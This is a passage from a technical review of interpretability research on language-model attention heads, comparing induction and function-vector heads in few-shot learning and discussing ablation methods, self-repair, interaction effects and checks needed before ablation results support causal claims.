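| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Removing only 1 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B, about ten of them, lowered accuracy on the letter task to 59.7 per cent.

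Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1 per cent of Llama's heads cut this gain by 64 per cent if they were induction heads and by 12 per cent if they were chosen at random. For sentiment, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy with ten examples by more than the examples had raised it, so they no longer helped. For hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

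The "pattern blocked" column comes from a more specific test, which kept the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt, such as the labels. In Llama this did somewhat less damage than removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it did more. A blocked head has to attend elsewhere, so it may add misleading information, whereas an average output would only be uninformative.

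Crosbie and Shutova interpret this as evidence that the heads matter because of the induction pattern. But the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J also attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Blocking attention to those answers would disable these heads too, so the test cannot distinguish them from induction heads.

### Sparing the heads that rank high on both scores

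Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They classified the top 2 per cent of heads on each score as heads of that kind, which gives about 20 of each kind in a model with 1,024 heads.

The sets of induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

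To measure importance, they replaced heads' outputs with their averages over the task prompts, starting with 1 per cent of the heads and going up to 20 per cent. They then tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt and 100 prompts per task. The function-vector scores came from 26 other tasks.

The initial results partly agreed with those of Crosbie and Shutova. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, although removing function-vector heads lowered it further. The two accuracy curves also converged as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped. For example, a head might rank fifth for induction and thirtieth by function-vector score, so removing it as an induction head also removes whatever it contributes as a function-vector head.

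Their solution was ablation with exclusion:

1. Rank all heads by induction score, and separately by function-vector score.
2. Protect the top 2 per cent of the function-vector ranking.
3. Go down the induction ranking, skip any protected head, and ablate the first $n$ of the rest.
4. Do the reverse for function-vector heads, with the top 2 per cent of the induction ranking protected.
5. Compare both results with the ablation of $n$ random heads.

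If $R_I(n)$ is the set of heads ablated in step 3 and $F_{2\%}$ is the protected set, then

$$R_I(n) = \text{the } n \text{ heads with the highest induction scores among those not in } F_{2\%}.$$

With this change, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning, and that the earlier damage came mostly from heads with both properties.

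The same problem can arise with any pair of scores. Suppose accuracy depends only on how well heads perform the task, and heads that perform it well also tend to have high prefix-matching scores. The important heads will then rank high on prefix matching, and removing the top prefix-matching heads will lower accuracy, even if prefix matching contributes nothing. So an overlap between an importance ranking and an operation ranking doesn't show that the operation is why those heads matter. A small overlap at the top doesn't rule this problem out, because an ablation that removes 20 per cent of the heads goes much further down both lists.

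Excluding heads that rank high on both scores can understate the importance of induction, because some of those heads may matter for their induction behaviour. The comparison also gives function-vector heads an advantage, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score comes from attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. These objections weaken the claim that induction is unimportant more than the claim that function-vector heads matter.

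### Why earlier studies reached a different answer

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the disagreement. Earlier work often measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, did not control for the correlation between the two scores, and in some cases used only small models. They consider the choice of measure the most important.

In their models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank with size. This is the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. An invented example shows how the two measures can come apart. Suppose a model's loss is 3.2 at the 50th token and 2.8 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4:

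| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Set A | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Set B | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

Removing set A does more damage at both positions, but the token-loss difference doesn't register it because the two increases cancel.

Real models show something similar. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, applied ablation with exclusion to three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. When they removed 9 per cent of the heads by function-vector score, the damage to next-token prediction levelled off early in the text, but when they removed the same share by induction score, it kept growing with position. The token-loss difference is therefore much more sensitive to removing induction heads than function-vector heads.

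In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the training loss if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the text. The "Kong" in a second "Hong Kong" would not count, because an induction head could predict it. This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss. The model's token-loss difference got worse during training, but its average few-shot accuracy ended close to that of a normally trained model. When Şahin and colleagues measured the token-loss difference only at positions where copying could not help, the two models were about equal, and the normal model no longer showed the sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues had observed.

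The choice of measure can't explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, because they measured few-shot accuracy, and they did so in models larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The uncontrolled correlation is the only one of the three reasons that applies to them.

The tasks probably matter as well. The right answer to a "Foo" or "Bar" question is always a word that appears in the examples. In many of the tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as giving opposites or capital cities, the model usually has to produce a word that is not in the prompt. But some of their tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, average accuracy over 34 tasks fell from 20.6 to 15.1 per cent in the normal model, but rose from 19.5 to 22.1 per cent in the HAPAX model. A fair amount of few-shot accuracy can therefore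 come from copying too.

The most striking result in favour of induction heads also comes from classification. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) removed the top 10 per cent of induction heads from Llama-2-70B, and accuracy fell from 80.6 to 2.5 per cent. When they removed random heads instead, accuracy was 79.1 per cent. However, they identified induction heads by their attention on the task prompts and did not exclude function-vector heads, so the removed group may include many of them.

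An accuracy of 2.5 per cent is also far worse than guessing among the labels. In this test the model could answer with any word in its vocabulary, so it had presumably stopped producing labels. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so accuracy in their two-way tasks fell no lower than about 50 per cent.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, by Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), supports this interpretation. It distinguishes heads that promote the set of possible labels from heads that favour the right label over the others. The top 10 per cent of induction heads in Llama-3-8B ranked, on average, in roughly the top 20 per cent for promoting the set, but only around the top 50 per cent for favouring the right label. On this account, induction heads in classification mainly steer the model towards the possible labels.

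The relative importance of function-vector heads and induction heads can also depend on how a model's layers are built. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a "grown" model, which started with four layers and gained more by copying blocks of them, and a "looped" model, which runs the same block of eight layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance, consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's earlier finding. But large ablations of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

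### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or falling slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Many of them had earlier been induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head.

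Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone: the model learns this simple operation early, and some heads then replace it with a more effective one. This fits the order of events and the one-way change, but not the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with some other operation, and its induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied. However, removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still affects performance, which counts against this explanation. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation but call both conjectures.

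Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads became strong. Eight checkpoints are too few to tell whether those early gains came from induction or from something else the model learned at that stage.

To test the stepping-stone idea, Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training. HAPAX comes close to that experiment. In the normally trained model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, but only one did in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was about two-thirds lower than the normal model's. Leaving out the same number of random positions had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000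 steps, so training on fewer tokens does not alone explain the drop.

Even so, few-shot ability on tasks that cannot be solved by copying emerged at about the same time in both models. Function-vector heads still formed, and removing them still hurt performance. Function-vector heads therefore do not require a sudden, strong development of induction heads, at least at this scale. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea remains possible, because HAPAX did not eliminate prefix matching entirely. The training run also ended at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads begin to appear in the Pythia models, so it provides little information about their later growth.

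Part of the shared history may go back to a model's random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained copy of the model. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among those that became strong at prefix matching in normal training. Some heads may therefore be predisposed to prefix matching, whatever they later use the information for.

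### Copying words, meanings and rules

Whether induction heads matter also depends on what counts as induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name. A word such as "waxwing" may consist of several tokens. If a head's output at the token just before the word already raises the probability of the word's second token, the head is probably copying the word as a unit.

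To find such heads, Feucht and colleagues placed a word after random tokens in the first half of a prompt and repeated the random tokens in the second half. They then changed the first half so that the model had nothing to copy, and restored the output of one head at a time. The concept-copying score is how much this increased the probability of the word's second token. The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the increase in the probability of the first of those tokens. Both scores come from interventions, unlike prefix-matching scores. The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both.

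Removing the two groups had different effects in Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |

The model could still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by either route. Without its top 32 token-copying heads, it began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy exactly. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effect of removing token-copying heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. When words were a single token long, the separation was weaker in Llama-2-7B too.

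Concept-copying and function-vector scores were weakly correlated, and in both Llama models the same head scored highest on both. But the two groups of heads had different effects when Feucht and colleagues moved their outputs between translation prompts. Outputs of concept-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about the word "child" made the model answer a Japanese–Chinese prompt with the Chinese word for "child", so these heads supplied the meaning. Outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt made the model answer a German–Russian prompt in English without changing which word it translated, so these heads supplied the task.

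Other researchers have found induction over things more abstract than words. According to *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), some heads predict the next item in an abstract pattern, such as ABA, whichever words fill the slots. The paper describes the outputs of these "symbolic induction heads" as function vectors. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar mechanism for sums in which every answer is one too high. A group of heads infers the "add one" rule from the examples and applies it to the new sum, with each head supplying part of the rule. Both results suggest that some function-vector heads perform a form of induction, which is close to Yin and Steinhardt's second explanation.

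Earlier work had reported a correlation of 0.82 between the two kinds of head, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the connection by intervention. In Gemma 2-2B, adding the function vector for a pattern to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent for ABA and from 11 to 89 per cent for ABB. Removing seven symbolic induction heads then lowered accuracy for ABA to 65 per cent but left ABB at 89 per cent. The function vector could apparently replace those heads' output completely for ABB but only partly for ABA, a difference that a single correlation doesn't show.

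Function-vector heads may not all help with the task, either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, searched three Pythia models for heads that respond to the labels in the examples. Wang selected heads by their direct contributions to the answer, so they may not match the groups in other studies. The prompts showed pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. Some of the heads supported the right label and others, which Wang calls cancellers, suppressed it. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type, though replacing the outputs with their averages helped less consistently. One group of cancellers supported the right answer when the task changed to antonyms.

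## Why can the scores of single components not simply be added up?

Suppose that a model's performance on a prompt ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on only two heads, A and B. If either head is enough on its own, removing one does not change performance, but removing both reduces it to 0. If the model needs both heads, removing either one reduces performance to 0, and removing the other has no further effect. In a third case, each head independently supplies half of the performance.

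| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | Each head supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction (joint loss minus sum) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the single scores gives the correct total loss only in the third case. The sum leaves out the loss entirely when the heads are redundant, and counts the same loss twice when both heads are needed.

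The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. To apply it to heads, one removes them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the loss caused by removing each head. With two heads, A and B, A scores 0.5 whether either head is enough or both are needed. Removing A causes a loss of 0 when it is removed first and 1 when it is removed second if either head is enough, and the reverse if both are needed.

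The reason for the tie is easier to see in terms of interactions. Let $E(M)$ be the loss from removing a set of heads $M$. For a pair, the interaction is

$$I(A,B) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\}).$$

Larger groups have interactions of their own, which measure what remains after one accounts for all the smaller groups inside them. The Shapley value of head $i$ divides each interaction equally among the heads involved:

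$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

For redundant heads this gives $0 + 1/2$, and for heads that are both needed it gives $1 - 1/2$. Shapley values always add up to the joint loss, so they share out the credit fairly. But they combine a head's own effect with its interactions, so distinguishing redundancy from dependence requires the interactions themselves.

### Backup heads

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small contains something close to the redundant pair. Three heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the end of the prompt. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, labelled backup name movers in earlier work on this circuit, made up for much of the loss, with their combined direct contribution rising from 0.57 to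 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been making up for part of the loss. Single removal underestimates the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate when the name movers are removed and contribute much less when the name movers are in place.

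McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had already found this kind of self-repair between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, although only a few later layers reacted. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout.

### What causes self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on general text. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

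$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3, or 60 per cent. Rushing and Nanda found this partial repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but the amount varied so much from token to token that they give no overall percentage. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

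Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the final prediction, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. A head that contributes to the right answer often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which amplifies everything that is left:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}.$$

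If a head contributes 0.5 of a token's logit of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2 per cent change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this as a rough indication.

The other cause they identify is erasure. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later FFN neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron stops subtracting. Removing the neuron raises it by 0.7. The two scores add up to a rise of 0.4, but removing both components lowers the logit by 0.3, so the sum has the wrong sign. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The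 neurons responsible differed between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that models have backups because many layers correct whatever errors remain in the answer built up so far in the stream. On this view, a later head does a job only if earlier heads have not already done it. In support of this, the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text, and they began to do so on the indirect-object task when given the stream that the name movers normally read. Informal observation suggested that previous-token heads and induction heads do not have backups. If this is right, self-repair is unlikely to explain why removing induction heads has so little effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models.

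### How much does the rest of the model restore?

More recent measurements suggest that the answer depends heavily on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the heads that retrieve the name in the indirect-object task and traced where the missing contribution went. Their accounting is exact apart from a very small residual:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

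Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. $R$ comes from heads that normally lower the answer's logit and now lower it less. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and FFNs, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from $B$ and 0.32 from $R$.

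They then compared six Pythia models at the same deficit, $D = 0.5$. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model restored only about a quarter of the deficit, leaving about 0.38. Much of the difference came from the suppressing heads. In normal operation, these heads lowered the answer's logit by about 1.1 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues report the same trend with size in the OPT family.

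On this task, then, single removal could miss all of the heads' contribution in a small model and about a quarter of it in a larger one. Much of what researchers know about backups comes from GPT-2 small, so it may exaggerate the problem for larger models. But a model with 12 billion parameters is still small by current standards, and one task is weak evidence.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are active even before another component fails, although the word "backup" suggests they are idle until then. An ordinary ablation can't settle this, because it compares only two states, with and without the signal. They therefore varied the signal's strength $\lambda$ gradually, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer).

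The task was to judge whether a statement is true, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two FFN neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed the activity of these neurons and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

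where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A component that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights, because they push harder against the verdict the stronger the signal is. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well.

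In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' response grew step by step as more name movers were removed. The 52 counterweights are not a representative sample, though, because the researchers chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood.

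Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked to rescaling, far less than the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda reported for heads, but the two figures measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues also swapped activity between almost identical sentences, which probably changes the size of the residual stream much less than inserting a head's output from an unrelated text.

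### Testing a candidate after removing a known set

OPT-66B has 4,608 heads, which form more than 10 million pairs and a vastly greater number of larger sets, so any method for scoring sets has to choose which ones to test.

The method of Gong and colleagues starts from a set $S$ that the researcher already knows to be important. It measures how much the effect of removing a candidate $u$ grows once $S$ is gone:

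$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. With $S = \{A\}$, head B scores $1 - 0 = 1$ if either head is enough and $0 - 1 = -1$ if both are needed. Unlike the Shapley value, this score separates the two cases. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on a component's activity, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model can always tell an idle backup from an irrelevant component.

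With the three name movers as $S$, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score computed on the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the method's figure fell to 40 per cent, so it was picking up backups for these name movers in particular. The method was much less accurate in 12 tests on several groups of heads, where its average rank correlation with directly measured repair was 0.12, though the correlation was positive in 11 of them.

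The method needs two evaluations per candidate, plus two that all candidates share. It captures interactions of any size between one candidate and $S$, but not interactions between candidates. If two backups can each replace $S$, removing either one after $S$ may do no damage, in which case both will score zero.

### Regression on random ablations

COAR, from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, doesn't require a known set. The researcher removes many random sets of components, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear regression:

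$$f(\text{set } C \text{ removed}) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i.$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of component $i$, averaged over many states of the rest of the model.

Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 pieces, one per weight vector, and removed a random 2.5 per cent of them 200,000 times. They then used their method, COAR, to fit a score for each piece to the results. These scores predicted the effects of new random removals of the same size with an average correlation of 0.85. For Phi-2, a larger Microsoft model, they used 100,000 removals on yes-or-no questions, and the correlation was 0.66. They compared COAR with single-removal scores on an image classifier, where the correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for single removal.

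The scores are still additive, which makes them unreliable for particular pairs of components. Suppose a researcher removes 2.5 per cent of components at a time, and the model needs only one of two heads, A or B, to do a task. When A is missing, B is still present about 97.5 per cent of the time, so the regression gives A a score of about 0.025. If the model needs both heads, A scores about 0.975. If the researcher removed half of the components each time, A would score 0.5 in both cases, which is also its Shapley value. The scores therefore depend on how much of the model the researcher removes at once.

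For the redundant pair, the regression at 2.5 per cent predicts that removing both heads will have an effect of 0.05, when the true effect is 1. Only about one in 1,600 random test removals includes both heads, so this error would hardly affect the correlation. COAR also takes a lot of computation, because it needs one forward pass per random removal for every example explained. Shah and colleagues found that they could use a fifth as many removals for image classifiers with only a small loss of accuracy.

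### Greedy search and learned masks

Greedy search builds a set one component at a time and rescores the remaining components after each choice. To find the most damaging set, it starts with the component whose removal does the most harm, then tests removing each of the others along with it. This avoids double counting, because once a head is in the set, adding another head whose removal causes the same loss does not raise the total. But the search can overlook a redundant pair, because removing either head alone does no damage, so neither gets picked first.

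Removing the least important head from the full model, rescoring the remaining heads, and repeating solves that problem, because B's score rises once A is gone. Bansal and colleagues did not rescore the heads between removals when they pruned OPT-66B.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares greedy search, a learned mask and "top-k" selection, which takes the components with the highest single scores. One of its tasks measures gender bias. For the prompt "The technician told the customer that she", the stereotypical continuation is "could pay with cash", which makes the customer the woman, and the non-stereotypical one is "had completed the repair". The researchers replaced the attention weights of selected heads with those from the same prompt with "he". The score is the relative change in the ratio of the non-stereotypical continuation's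 probability to the stereotypical one's, so 0.2 means that the ratio rose by 20 per cent.

The mask gives each component a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal value with its value on the other prompt. Gradient descent then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the bias score. The second term keeps the set small and the third pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1. Without such a push, an earlier method left many values near 0.5, and rounding them changed the result. All values start at 0.5, which helps with redundancy. When B is already half replaced, replacing more of A makes a difference.

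For the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, the results were:

| Selection method | Score with 10% of heads | Score with 40% of heads | Evaluations of the dataset | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 1,000 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 384 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | about 47,000 | 357.3 |
| Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 15 passes of gradient descent | 1.6 |

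Greedy search found the best sets but took 229 times as long as the mask, which did nearly as well. Top-k was not far behind with 10 per cent of the heads, so the single scores were a reasonable guide here, but not in Llama-3.2-1B. In that model, top-k's score fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the set grew from 10 to 40 per cent of the heads, while the mask's rose from 0.366 to 2.449.

Yan and colleagues also directly measured interactions between pairs of components in GPT-2 small by subtracting the two single scores from the joint score. For pairs of heads from three layers, the difference ranged from about −0.0004 to 0.0048, far below the model's best single-head score of 0.105. For pairs of whole FFN layers, on a different set of prompts about professions, it ranged from about −37 to 11.

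Some of the difference for FFN layers may come from the measure rather than the model. The score is based on a ratio, and independent effects on a ratio multiply. If two layers each independently make the ratio five times as large, each scores 4, but together they make it 25 times as large and score 24. That is 16 more than the sum of their separate scores, a difference that would disappear if the score used the logarithm of the ratio.

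A learned mask can in principle respond to interactions of any size, but gradient descent may not find the best set of components. The mask also doesn't show which of the selected components are redundant and which depend on each other. When several sets work equally well, another run may find a different one, as Nam and colleagues saw with their gates.

### Shapley values from pairs

Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of heads, which means 4,096 subsets for the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs:

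$$\phi_i \approx I(i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} I(i,j).$$

The formula assumes that groups of three or more add little beyond what their pairs add. This assumption fails when any one of three heads is enough. Only removing all three does damage, so each head's exact value is 1/3, but the formula gives 0. Bouchaffra's own results also count against the assumption. The term for one group of three heads in GPT-2's first layer was −5.4, about as large in magnitude as the terms for pairs (5.4 to 6.2).

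Bouchaffra defines the value of a group of heads as the entropy of their attention patterns, or how varied they are, over 500 mathematics problems. These numbers therefore do not measure effects on the model's output. The term for a pair is the information that the two heads' patterns share, and it counts as positive. As a result, a head that duplicates others gets a higher score, which is the opposite of what one would want when choosing heads to remove.

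The sample also looks too small. Nearly all the pairs in BERT's first layer had a value of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value possible with 500 problems. If every head has a different pattern on every problem, the calculation gives this value regardless of how the heads are related. The same limit could produce the negative terms for groups of three, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

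Removing the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better when less than about 12 per cent of heads were removed. The scores take little compute because they require no ablations, only the attention patterns from one run over the data. But the method considers only pairs of heads within the same layer, so it can't detect a backup head in a later layer than the head it replaces.

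## What checks does a score need before it supports a causal claim?

Ablation changes a model and measures the result, whereas an attention pattern shows only which tokens a head attends to. For this reason, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that intervening on heads gives stronger evidence than attention patterns or correlations. These kinds of evidence can disagree. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that, in a model of gene activity in single cells, zeroing the five heads ranked highest for gene regulation did not change performance at all. Disabling a feed-forward network elsewhere in the model did lower performance slightly, so the measure could detect damage.

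A drop in performance after ablation can still have several explanations. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined these in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The main task was to complete a repeated list of four random words, so the right answer after "lamp river coin grass. lamp river coin" is "grass". The control task was to add two numbers up to 20.

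### Does the code remove one head?

The heads in a layer each compute a short vector, and the model joins these end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If $z_h$ is the vector from head $h$ and $W_O^h$ is the block of the matrix that acts on it, the layer adds

$$W_O z = \sum_h W_O^h z_h$$

to the residual stream. Removing head $h$ means setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. In GPT-2 small the joined vector and the product both have 768 entries, 64 for each of the 12 heads, so it is easy to zero 64 entries of the product by mistake. Every entry of the product mixes contributions from all 12 heads.

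Suppose two heads output one number each, $z = (3, 1)$, and the output matrix has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. The matrix times $z$ is $(5, 2)$. Setting the first head's number to zero changes the product to $(2, -1)$, but zeroing the first entry of the product gives $(0, 2)$, so the second operation is not equivalent to removing the first head.

Huang found this mistake in an existing program and compared its scores with the correct ones. The correlation between the two sets was 0.057, and their top-five lists had no head in common. The same was true in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, where the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code runs without an error message and produces a normal-looking ranking, so one has to test for the problem directly. Huang's test checks that the ablation zeroes the requested head's numbers before the multiplication and leaves all the others unchanged.

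*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. A different bug caused its first gradient estimates to leave out every route through later attention layers. In a test on one summary, those estimates had a correlation of only 0.36 with exact ablation. Fixing the code raised the correlation to 0.84.

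Saha Roy also ran the same input six times without changing anything. The results varied with a standard deviation of 0.046 nats, the unit of natural-log probability, because the hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. Saha Roy therefore treats single-head effects below about 0.14 nats as indistinguishable from zero.

### Can the measure register the change?

GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the word lists right and none of the additions, so accuracy on the additions could not fall any further. Accuracy on the word lists could show a large loss but might not show a moderate one.

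Log-probability can change in both cases. The right word averaged −0.83 nats, a probability of about 0.44. The five heads that Huang selected lowered this by 0.41 nats each on average, which would reduce the probability to about 0.29. The right word can easily remain the model's first choice at 0.29, since the rest of the probability is spread over many other words, so someone who measured only accuracy might conclude that these heads do nothing.

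### Do the selected heads matter more than comparable ones?

The top five of 144 scores will tend to include some that are high partly by chance. Huang therefore selected heads on 100 word lists and measured their effects on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Huang then compared the selected heads with random sets of five:

| Heads | Average loss of log-probability on new prompts | Middle 90 per cent of draws |
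|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 nats | |
| 1,000 random sets | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 random sets from the same layers | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The last row is included because removing heads from some layers may do more damage than removing them from others, whatever the task. None of the 2,000 random sets reached 0.412. These figures are averages over heads removed one at a time, so they do not measure the effect of removing all five together, which could differ because of self-repair and other interactions.

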